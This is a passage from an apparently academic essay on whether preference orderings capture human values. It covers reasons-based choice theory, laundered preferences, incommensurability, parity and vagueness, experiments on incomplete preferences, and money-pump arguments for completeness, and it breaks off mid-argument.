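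That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that the reasons are any more stable than the preferences. People sometimes think of a justification only after they have decided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories on which reasons don't normally cause our actions at all, and answer that reasons can still justify them. The students who reversed their preferences probably cared about the same two things throughout, winning money and not losing it, but had trouble combining them.

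### Did anyone say that preferences replace reasons?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman would accept much of the omission argument but deny that it is an objection to economics. His *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) defends the economist's broad sense of "preference", in which Bonnie, who had promised to babysit, preferred to stay at home. Preferences in this sense are total evaluations. If Jill ranks her options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would help her uncle, her evaluation is partial.

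If a preference is a total evaluation of the options, it includes the agent's commitments. The boy who would take the small apple out of good manners prefers, all things considered, to take it, because he considers manners relevant. Economists need preferences and beliefs together to determine what people choose, which they wouldn't do if preferences excluded moral commitments. But a total evaluation needn't be careful. It may rest on a whim, or the agent may abandon it as soon as they think about it.

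Economists mostly take these rankings as given. According to Hausman, a typical economist treats the question of where preferences come from as outside economics. Hausman thinks this is sensible for many predictions and explanations, but a very poor choice for anyone who wants to understand how people deliberate. In *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011), he also rejected the view that preferences are matters of taste that nobody can rationally assess. An economist who records that two groups rank free speech differently therefore needn't treat their disagreement like a difference in taste for ice cream.

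He also sees a danger in taking too much as given. If economists knew only people's preferences among the things they can choose, they could explain David's choices only by saying that he preferred what he chose. They avoid this by explaining people's preferences among actions by their beliefs about what those actions will lead to and their preferences among those consequences. In Hausman's voting example, knowing that someone voted for candidate P over candidate Q helps us predict her choice between R and S only if we can infer from her vote which policies and personalities she prefers. Nora and Felix are like two people who voted for P for different reasons, and option E is like a new candidate.

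*What Preferences Really Are* (2018), by Erik Angner, argues that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, but that preferences in economics don't need an explicit definition like his. This disagreement makes little difference to the omission argument. An economist who wants to predict car sales can agree that her theory omits people's reasons and keep using it, but preferentists in AI alignment can't do the same, because they claim that preferences adequately represent human values.

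### Put the reasons into the outcomes

A preferentist might instead try to include reasons in the ordering by describing the options more fully. John Broome examined this idea in the early 1990s using the example of a timid man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly.

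His preferences seem to go round in a circle. They don't if staying at home after turning down a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Only the first is cowardly. Maurice can then rank the four outcomes like this:

home (having refused Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ climbing ≻ home (having refused to climb)

The ordering is transitive, and his reason is now part of one of the options. We can do the same for Nora by describing E as betraying a friend. This is fair because the axioms already require very full descriptions. Hausman points out that Jack can't simply prefer two scoops of ice cream to one. His preference depends on whether he has had a large dinner, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. Strictly speaking, he has to rank complete states of the world.

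If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, no choice can count against the theory that people choose according to a preference ordering. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, only because she can't concentrate. We can still remove the cycle by treating A when B was available as a different outcome from A when C was available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a similar worry about utility functions. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, we might suppose that she likes apples better. Or we might assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, and less to every other. That function fits her behaviour just as well, and we could construct one like it for whatever she bought.

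Broome's answer was to restrict the descriptions. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts as such a difference, but the mere fact that Rome was the alternative doesn't. This stops the theory from being empty, but somebody now has to decide which differences make a preference rational, and the ordering doesn't contain that information. In Maurice's case, that person has to understand "cowardly", which is as thick a concept as "courageous".

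We might avoid such judgments by allowing any difference that the agent herself cares about, which is closer to how economists work. Hausman discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before an important meeting, to keep her nerves steady. He would distinguish drinks on stressful days from drinks on other days, and add further distinctions only if something else, such as a sore throat, made them necessary. If we added a distinction after every surprising choice, we could explain any choice but would predict none. We can avoid this by deciding what the agent cares about from evidence other than the choice we are trying to explain, such as what she tells us or what she does elsewhere.

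The thick concept of cowardice makes the story about Maurice testable. If he really wants to avoid cowardice, he should also be reluctant to refuse other frightening challenges, and he should be happy to stay at home once bad weather has closed the mountain. We could not predict this from the label "home, having refused to climb" alone. So Broome's method does answer the omission argument, in the sense that an ordering of outcomes described in this way can contain much of what Maurice values. But that content comes from the description, since the ordering only ranks the outcomes. If thick concepts are shapeless, with no neutral pattern behind them, we couldn't have written the description in neutral terms.

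The method also creates a problem for anyone who wants to define preferences by choices. Completeness requires Maurice to rank staying at home after refusing to climb against staying at home without having had the chance, but he can never choose between them, because he either had the chance to climb or didn't.

### Derive the preferences from reasons

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) build reasons into rational choice theory. They treat a reason as a proposition that is true of some options and false of others, such as "the dish is poisonous". At any time a certain set of reasons motivates the agent, and if that set changes, her preferences may change too. A minister who cares only about cheap oil may prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy, and may change her mind once she also cares that an invasion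 means war.

They impose two axioms:

- If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If new reasons begin to motivate her, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those two stays the same.

They prove that an agent's preferences meet both axioms, across all the sets of reasons that might motivate her, if and only if a single weighing relation lies behind them. This relation ranks combinations of reasons. Write M(x) for the motivating reasons that are true of x. Then, for every M,

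x ≽ y if and only if M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y).

In one of their examples, an agent has two possible reasons to prefer a health system, that it is available to everyone (A) and that it is cheap for her (C). Suppose she ranks A and C together above A alone, A alone above C alone, and C alone above neither. When both reasons motivate her, she has a strict ranking of the four possible systems. When only A does, she is indifferent to the price and prefers the two systems that cover everyone. When only C does, she prefers the two cheap systems. When neither does, she is indifferent between all four. This one weighing relation generates all four orderings, and a theorist who knew only her current ordering could not work out the others.

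An agent's weighing relation can be circular even when her preferences are transitive. Dietrich and List imagine a market with a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. An agent might rank "fast" above "big", "big" above "green", and "green" above "fast". Her preferences among the three cars can still be transitive for each set of motivating reasons, because every car has exactly two of the properties. Dietrich and List show that the circle can't occur if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an option with exactly those properties. In this example, that would require a car that is only fast, such as a Ferrari, a car that is only big, such as an old diesel van, and so on. A theorist who sees only her preferences among the original three cars could miss that she has no coherent view about which properties matter more.

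This theory answers the omission argument by dropping the disputed claim. We now calculate a single preference ordering from the reasons that motivate the agent and how she weighs them. Felix and Nora might weigh reasons the same way and differ only in which ones motivate them.

Dietrich and List leave open which propositions count as reasons, and whether their theory brings in thick concepts depends on this. They consider a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, begins to care whether Bordeaux is served at dinner, and then prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. This seems to break their second axiom. They reply that another reason must have begun to motivate him as well, such as "the food is sophisticated". That is quite plausible, but "sophisticated" evaluates the food as well as describing it. And if we can always find another reason when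 the axiom seems to fail, no choice can violate it. The theory then needs a restriction on reasons for the same purpose as Broome's restriction on outcomes.

In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We could predict your choice just as well by assuming that you care about the colour of the cup. Dietrich and List could rule this out by saying that only your actual reasons count, but then they couldn't use their theory to explain what a reason is, because the theory would already rely on that idea. As with option E, we could still tell the two explanations apart with a new case, because they predict different choices if we swap the cups.

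Schwarz also notices that the theory covers only reasons that you care about in themselves. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but you care about staying dry, and the rain matters only because it affects which option will keep you dry. "Because it enables trust" looks like the same kind of reason as the rain, at least for someone who values honesty only as a means. Ordinary expected utility theory can represent her as believing that honesty leads to trust and as giving trust a high utility. The omission argument is still right that her preferences among acts, taken alone, don't show which part comes from belief and which from value.

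### Launder the preferences

Felix's fear, Nora's loyalty and a gambler's craving are all motivating reasons, so nothing so far separates conviction from addiction. Some economists and philosophers therefore propose correcting people's preferences before relying on them, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called laundering. Edelman and colleagues list several methods. Behavioural economists distinguish the preferences people's behaviour shows from those that should count for policy. Welfare economists set aside choices people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Others ask what a person would prefer with full information and after reflection, or which preferences she would prefer to have.

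Counting the preferences people would have if they were informed improves on taking every choice at face value. Romeo would not have taken the poison if he had known Juliet was alive. Information corrects that kind of mistake, and the correction hardly depends on anyone's values. Addiction is more difficult, because a smoker may know every statistic about lung cancer and go on smoking. We could ask whether he would prefer to have no craving, but other people may have shaped that preference too. A boy who loves dancing may wish he didn't because his classmates laugh at him, and his love of dancing seems more his own than his wish to lose it.

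We need to know which influences distort a preference and which improve it. Grief, love, hunger and a good teacher can all change what we want. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferentists can't sort these influences without relying on views about authenticity and human flourishing from outside the theory of preference. A defender could write a neutral list of distorting conditions, such as a certain level of alcohol in the blood. That may work well for a particular purpose, as it does in traffic law. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and she will do it using thick concepts, by asking when people are being manipulated, exploited or led astray.

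She could let the agent decide which influences are distorting, and exclude only those. This seems a better reply than Edelman and colleagues allow, because it doesn't rely on anyone else's idea of a good life. The smoker decides whether his craving counts, but to do so he needs concepts such as addiction and weakness, which his ordering of options doesn't contain. And if someone has manipulated him successfully, he may not regard the influence as distorting.

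The preferentist can accept thick concepts. But she wanted a theory that would spare economists and engineers from saying what people should want, and laundering preferences brings back part of that task. Laundering also works only by removing preferences. If Felix reflected calmly and no longer feared blame, his ranking would have one less distortion, but we still wouldn't know whether he ranked A first out of loyalty, pride in his work or habit.

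To find that out, we would have to ask him about further options, and the possible options are endless. Edelman and colleagues point out that choosing the questions already requires some understanding of values. To discover whether a person has integrity, we might ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure or tell a truth that hurts, but we would think of those questions only if we knew roughly what integrity is. Similarly, option E separates Nora from Felix because sending that proof to the manager is disloyal and safe, and somebody with no idea of loyalty would have had no reason to ask about it.

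## When are two options incommensurable?

Nora and Felix could rank all their options, but their rankings left out their reasons. The second objection to preferences and utility functions is that people sometimes have no complete ranking, because some options are incommensurable.

### Units, trumps and gaps

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for several different things, and only one of them conflicts with completeness.

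The word "incommensurable" originally described lengths. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, but the diagonal is still longer. Values can similarly lack a common unit. We have no unit for comparing the enjoyment of watching television with that of falling in love, but, as Goodman (2021) points out in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, few of us would struggle to choose between them. A ranking without units is an ordinal ranking, and it can be complete.

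Other people call two values incommensurable when one outranks the other, which James Griffin called trumping. Liberty trumps wealth if any gain in liberty, however small, is better than any gain in wealth, however large. This too allows a complete ranking, because we can compare options by liberty first and use wealth only to break ties. A utility function may even represent it. If the value of extra wealth levels off below 10, and the smallest possible gain in liberty is worth 11, then any gain in liberty is worth more than any gain in wealth. Trumping conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms only if it extends to chances. Someone who prefers even the slimmest chance of more liberty to any sum of money can still rank every option, but she violates their continuity axiom because no gamble on liberty is exactly as good to her as the money.

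Completeness fails only if neither of two options is better than the other and they are not equally good. This is a relation between options, not between values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with fruit. Apples and oranges differ in kind for every shopper, but one shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another has no preference between the same two bundles and isn't indifferent either.

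This matters for the value pluralism of Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are several ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, which can conflict and which we can't reduce to a single one. People often infer that options which serve different values must be incommensurable, but that doesn't follow. A great composer is more creative than a hopeless sculptor, although music and sculpture are creative in different ways. A person could also believe in only one ultimate value and still find some options incommensurable. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so a small refined pleasure and a large crude one might be incommensurable even if nothing but pleasure matters. (Some philosophers doubt that someone who says this really believes in only one value.)

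Comparisons also have to be made in some respect. Job A is clearly better than job B for security and worse for creativity. When we ask whether the jobs are incommensurable, we are asking about their overall goodness as jobs. According to *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002), this overall goodness may be just a list of everything relevant to the choice.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the job-seeker has thought carefully about the secure job A and the creative job B, and prefers neither. She may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. To find out which, we can add a $500 bonus to A and call the new offer A+. She prefers A+ to A, because it is the same job with more money. If she still doesn't prefer A+ to B, she wasn't indifferent between A and B.

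This follows from transitivity. Suppose that she was indifferent, so that A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Then:

1. A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so by transitivity A+ ≽ B.
2. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+. But she strictly prefers A+ to A.
3. So B ≽ A+ is false, and she strictly prefers A+ to B.

If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B. She doesn't, so she has a preferential gap between A and B. This doesn't settle whether having such a gap is irrational.

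The same argument works for goodness instead of preference. Suppose neither job A nor job B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. Then A and B aren't equally good either, so they are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at it and R. Duncan Luce presented it, crediting Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value and morality in the 1980s.

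When the job-seeker gave security and creativity equal weight, each job scored 11. A bonus worth a tenth of a point would raise A to 11.1, so she would prefer A. If she doesn't, she isn't using a fixed weight. A large enough bonus would still lead her to choose A, so her gap covers only a limited range of salaries.

One way to resist the argument is to deny that indifference is transitive. You may not care whether your coffee has no grains of sugar or one, or one grain or two, but still care whether it has none or a thousand. So a bonus too small to notice can't support the argument. The job-seeker does notice $500 when she compares A+ with A. But two very different jobs are harder to compare than two versions of the same job, so she might miss an equally large difference between A+ and B. This explanation is less likely if she still has no preference when the bonus is doubled or tripled.

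Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Suppose that job A would be worse than job B at a salary of $10,000 and better at $500,000, and that a one-dollar raise can never take A from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, A is neither worse nor better than B. The jobs can't be equally good at that salary either, because then 50 cents more would make A better and 50 cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

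The premise about the dollar seems suspect because it resembles the premise that removing one grain of sand can't turn a heap into something else. In the original version, the job-seeker could be wrong that A+ is no better than B. Philosophers have proposed five main explanations of these cases.

| Explanation | How A and B compare |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we don't know which |
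| Incomparability | Neither is better, they aren't equal, and no other comparison holds |
| Parity | Neither is better and they aren't equal, but a fourth comparison holds |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether A is better, B is better or they are equal |
| Several permissible rankings | Reason allows a preference for A and also allows one for B |

### Ignorance

Epistemicists, such as Donald Regan, think that one job is better or the two are equal, and that we are in no position to know which. This explains quite well why the bonus failed to settle the choice. If the job-seeker can't tell whether A is ten points better than B or ten points worse, a bonus worth a tenth of a point will leave her almost as unsure as before. If epistemicists are right, someone who knew everything relevant could always tell which option was better or that the two were equal.

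Chang replies with a case where we seem to know everything relevant. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea. You judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that you might have forgotten the coffee by the time you drink the tea. She answers that the example could use two dresses hanging side by side instead.

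An epistemicist could concede the cases of tea and dresses but maintain their view about careers, where nobody has this kind of authority. For those cases, Chang imagines a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent. Its members read everything, argue, consult experts and conclude that neither has shown more. They think they have good evidence for this conclusion and don't feel uncertain, so an epistemicist has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. That is a fair demand, though people do make systematic mistakes about their own preferences, as did the students who priced one bet higher but chose the other.

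Ignorance also doesn't explain why the job-seeker has no preference. Expected utility theory handles uncertainty by averaging utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If A and B had the same average, adding $500 to either one would make the job-seeker prefer it.

Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reach the same conclusion by a different argument, which starts from language. They hold that one of two things is always at least as tall as the other, at least as good as the other, and so on for every comparative. If they are right, the small-improvement argument has a false premise, even if we can't say which.

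### Incomparability

Raz's example was a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. He concluded that neither career is better, that they aren't equally good, and that there is nothing more to say about how they compare. On this view, the person's reasons don't settle the choice, and choosing either career wouldn't go against reason.

Elizabeth Anderson reached a similar position by asking what comparisons are for. She thought that when a comparison has no practical use, there is no truth about which thing is better. Ranking all works of art by their overall value, for example, seemed to her foolish and boring. Chang answers that we sometimes need such comparisons, as when a museum can afford only one of two paintings.

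It is harder to explain where incomparability begins. If the clarinettist's career gets steadily worse, until he is playing badly for no pay, law becomes clearly better. So if the two careers were incomparable at first, they became comparable at some point during the decline, but no single lost engagement seems important enough to have made the difference.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang turned this thought into an argument that some options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

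1. By the small-improvement argument, neither is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative.
2. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the last in one respect, and which ends with a dreadful sculptor called Talentlessi.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
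5. So we can work back up the series, one sculptor at a time, and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

If one option is neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good, a fourth relation, parity, must hold between them. Parity isn't transitive. In an example Goodman takes from Chang, apple pie with cream may be on a par with lemon sorbet, and the sorbet on a par with plain apple pie, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

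Chang admits that step 4 has exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh your well-being against mine, so we call one situation better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If we write your well-being first, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But if your well-being in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, that situation becomes (10, 10), which is better than the first. So a small change in one respect can make incomparable situations comparable. She therefore limits step 4 to cases where we can balance the different respects against each other. But someone who thinks that music and sculpture are incomparable will doubt that we can balance them.

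The larger worry is that step 4 seems plausible only because "comparable" is vague, just as we accept that adding one grain can't turn something into a heap only because "heap" is vague. Chang replies that comparability doesn't come in degrees. She also points out that good arguments can have the same form. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so any number reached by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable" is vague after all and that Chang's argument relies on that vagueness. If "comparable" is instead precise, someone who believes in incomparability can say that it begins at an exact point in the series, however odd that sounds, and step 4 assumes without argument that there is no such point.

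Parfit had proposed something similar to parity. If neither a novelist nor a poet deserves a literary prize more than the other, and a slightly better poet wouldn't deserve it more than the novelist either, he thought the novelist and the first poet might be imprecisely equal. He insisted that this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts, and that it didn't come from vague words.

### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

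John Broome thinks incommensurability does come from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't help. In the same way, the phrase "better job" may not fix exactly how much security should count. Suppose that any weight on security from 40% to 60% fits what we mean. At 40%, A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.8. At 60%, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.2. So it is indeterminate which job is better. Adding a bonus worth 0.1 to A doesn't change this, because B still scores higher at 40%. A bonus worth a whole point makes A better at every weight in that range.

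If the vagueness view is right, it undermines the small-improvement argument, because the argument's premise that A+ is not better than B is neither true nor false.

The two ideas might seem compatible. There could be a range of salaries at which the jobs really are incommensurable, with blurred edges where it is vague whether A has become better. Broome argues that there couldn't:

1. Suppose that, over some range of salaries, it is false that A is better than B and also false that B is better than A.
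2. If the top edge of this range is blurred, there is a salary at which it is indeterminate whether A is better, but still false that B is better.
3. If it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. (Broome calls this the collapsing principle.)
4. So at that salary A is better, and it wasn't indeterminate after all. The edge can't be blurred.
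5. But it would be very strange for the edge to be sharp to the cent. So there is no such range, and the whole area is vague.

Erik Carlson and others have produced counterexamples to the collapsing principle. The principle has some appeal, since A seems to be ahead if it has some claim to be better and B has none. But we can make a counterexample from the rule about your well-being and mine. Suppose that I am clearly better off in situation X than in situation Y, and that it is a borderline matter whether you are slightly worse off in X. Then Y can't be better, because I would be worse off in it. X is better only if you are not worse off in it, which is indeterminate. The principle implies that X is definitely better, which seems wrong.

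The vagueness view doesn't depend on this argument. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends it without the collapsing principle, because it can explain most of what puzzles us about incommensurability. We already know that our words are vague, so it would be simpler not to add a fourth relation. Broome's later chapter *Incommensurateness is vagueness* compares "better" with "redder". Sometimes neither of two colours seems redder, yet they don't seem equally red, and few people would conclude that they had discovered a new relation between colours. Broome calls his general arguments there inconclusive.

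Chang objects that vagueness leaves too little to decide. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, we can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to wonder about. But if we agree to define "better job" so that security has a weight of 55%, the job-seeker may still wonder which job to take. This is true, but it may only show that more depends on which job is better than on whether Herbert is bald, since people would go on wondering about Herbert too if his life depended on the answer.

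### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value in terms of the preferences it is rational to have. One option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it. Two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either one. So the weights from 40% to 60% might all be precise and reasonable. Somebody who settles on 45% will prefer B, somebody who settles on 55% will prefer A, and neither is making a mistake. The $500 bonus doesn't make A better than B because it is still reasonable to prefer B.

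On this account, options can be incommensurable even if nobody has a preferential gap. Every job-seeker could have a complete ranking of the jobs, and the jobs would still be on a par because reasonable people could rank them in opposite ways. Utility functions would then represent each person's preferences correctly, but none of them would be the truth about which job is better.

Rabinowicz counts preferring neither option as a further attitude that reason may permit. He gets 15 possible relations between two options, compared with Chang's four, by combining the possible preferences with what is required and what is permitted. He grants that these are only logical possibilities. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have also used sets of permissible rankings to measure how close two options are to being commensurable. On their measure, A is nearly better than B if nearly every permissible ranking puts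 A above B.

Johan Gustafsson objects that the arguments for parity between values work just as well for preferences, so anyone who accepts a fourth relation between options should accept a fourth kind of preference too. Some philosophers will also think the account gets the explanation backwards. They would say that reason requires us to prefer an option because it is better. If they are right, we still need to know why neither job is better.

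### Sartre's student

During the German occupation of France, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between going to England to join the Free French Forces and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. The choice was hard partly because he didn't know what would happen if he left. He might never have reached England, or he might have ended up behind a desk. Wang asks us to suppose that the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. He could still have found neither option better. Learning that he would contribute slightly more than he thought probably wouldn't have settled the choice.

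His anguish isn't what makes the options incommensurable. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. Her choice is at least as terrible as the student's, but the two outcomes may be equally bad. Griffin also warns that we often regret a loss just because nothing can replace what we gave up, so someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may still be sorry to miss the chocolate.

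Incommensurable options can be trivial. Wang can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings, and thinks that tossing a coin would be entirely appropriate. It would have been shocking if Sartre's student had tossed one. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, claims that when options are on a par, their relation never makes it permissible to settle the choice with a coin, and that this distinguishes parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. The holiday example is a problem for her claim because it suggests that we object to the coin when a choice is important, whatever the relation between the options. Chang could reply that saving time is a good enough reason to toss a coin over a holiday, but then it is hard to find a case that would test her claim.

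She thinks the student can do better than toss a coin, because he can give himself a new reason by committing to his mother or to the war. Raz also thought that such choices give us room to exercise our will. A vagueness theorist could describe the same decision as settling how much a son's duty should count. They can all agree about what the student might do next, which is partly why thought experiments haven't settled the dispute.

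### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Most experiments on choice can't detect gaps in people's preferences because they require people to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say they didn't know. They recruited 639 Americans online and offered them gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. The subjects compared each of these with 25 gambles. Each time, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them.

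To give subjects a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn their preferences from their answers, then choose a gamble for them in a question they hadn't seen. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know". Guessing could therefore cause it to learn the wrong preferences, and saying "I don't know" too often would leave it little to learn from.

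About 39% of subjects reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only 2.1% of the comparisons with the first gamble and 3.3% of those with the second. People reported indifference in 4.5% of comparisons. Those who reported any gaps averaged 3.3 in 50 questions, and the most anyone reported was 17.

Subjects also answered the same questions without the options of indifference or not knowing. When they had earlier stated a strict preference, they reversed it 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti treat the reversals as signs of gaps that people didn't report, and find at least one in 95% of subjects. But carelessness could also explain that figure. If everybody had complete preferences but answered 14% of questions carelessly, almost everyone would reverse at least one of about 45 answers. Better evidence for unreported gaps is that people reversed themselves most often on the questions where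 other subjects reported gaps, though careless answers should also be most common where two gambles are nearly equal in value.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked for evidence of incomplete preferences in people's choices. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that conflict with the combination of complete preferences and an axiom called certainty independence (roughly, that mixing two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one you prefer). These participants might have had incomplete preferences, or complete preferences that violate certainty independence. A second experiment separated these possibilities, and about half of the participants again behaved as if their preferences were incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive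 indifference can't explain the pattern.

Cettolin and Riedl's half and Nielsen and Rigotti's 3% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of comparisons. But the experiments suggest different causes. Cettolin and Riedl's results fit a model in which a person considers a range of probabilities and prefers an option only if it is better under all of them. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people who were unsure how likely a verb was reported gaps only slightly more often than people who were sure (43% against 36%). When the researchers gave about 300 new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of these gaps come from people's attitudes to risk rather than their beliefs.

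*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports a more recent experiment. It identifies the answers that a broad class of complete preferences could produce, and counts any answers outside that set as evidence of gaps in a person's preferences. Choices that violated expected utility theory often fell outside the set. The paper attributes people's deliberate randomising to indifference, a wish to hedge, and gaps, so a person who is happy to let a coin decide doesn't necessarily have a gap.

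These experiments can separate gaps from indifference fairly well. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% said they were indifferent and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also reported indifference mostly between similar gambles and gaps mostly between very different ones, as we'd expect from the small-improvement argument. Another check was whether people who couldn't rank a gamble against the $9 or $11 one avoided ranking an improved version of that gamble lower. This check is less useful, because 87% of the relevant answers passed it, but so did 89% of the answers after people had reported indifference.

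Separating gaps from uncertainty is harder. Telling people the probabilities removed most of their uncertainty about the world, but they may still have been uncertain about what they wanted. In a further treatment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes. When two gambles differed only in the hidden prizes, 36% said that they didn't know how they ranked them, and about half said so when the prizes were complicated formulas. These people only lacked information, but they gave the same answer as somebody with a gap would. An epistemicist can therefore read every "I don't know" in the main experiment as meaning that the person had a ranking but didn't know it. The answers also don't show whether two gambles were incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked.

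All of these gambles were also for money, so nobody had to weigh one kind of value against another. If people have gaps even between sums of a few dollars, they probably have some between careers too. But we can't tell from the figure of 2% or 3% how common those would be.

### Taboo trade-offs

Some people refuse to compare certain things. Raz imagined being offered a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. He thought that being a companion to someone partly involves believing that companionship and money are incommensurable, so anyone who could name a price would be incapable of the relationship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

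The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied this kind of indignation in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life with a million-dollar transplant or spend the money on other things the hospital needed. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

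People treated the choice between the boys as a hard one that deserved thought, but they treated the choice between a boy and the money as easy, and held it against the administrator that he didn't find it easy too. Their response to the second choice looks more like trumping than like a gap, and so does the indignant spouse's refusal. She would refuse both $10,000 and $10,500, so a small improvement makes no difference to her, but she fails the test's first condition because she prefers one of the options. Raz denied that this was trumping. He said that if companionship were simply worth more than money, people who give it up for money would be acting against reason, and he didn't think they were.

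Someone who refuses to name a price for something may still have one. Voters who would be horrified to hear a child's life valued in dollars don't usually demand that the government spend its whole budget on road safety. Their horror may reflect what they think a decent person would say more than how they rank the options.

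## Must a rational agent have complete preferences?

People who think carefully about two options sometimes still can't rank them. If rationality requires complete preferences, the job-seeker's inability to rank the secure job A against the creative job B is a flaw, and anyone who advises her should help her overcome it. Otherwise, it may reflect what she values, and anyone who supplies a ranking for her misrepresents her.

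A person can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if you were to compare them. Just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store, someone could have complete preferences over jobs she has never thought about. Her preferences have a gap only if there are two jobs she would compare and still not rank either at least as high as the other.

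### Two swaps and a lost bonus

The main argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose the job-seeker has an offer of A+, the version of job A with the $500 bonus, and has a gap between B and either version of A. A recruiter offers to swap A+ for B, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer A+ to B. He then offers to swap B for plain A, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer B to A. She has now lost $500 for nothing, even though she knew from the start what he would offer. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have preferred A+ to B and refused the first swap.

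But this version, which Chang suggested in 1997, shows only that she might lose the bonus. Her preferences don't force her to accept either swap. She could keep A+, or stop at B, having only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson therefore looks for a version in which a rational person with a gap would have to pay.

### Gustafsson's version

He first argues that the job-seeker shouldn't make even the first swap:

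1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, so it would be irrational to make both swaps.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and there is nothing wrong with the beliefs and preferences behind it, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational, because A+ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
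5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would stop at B.

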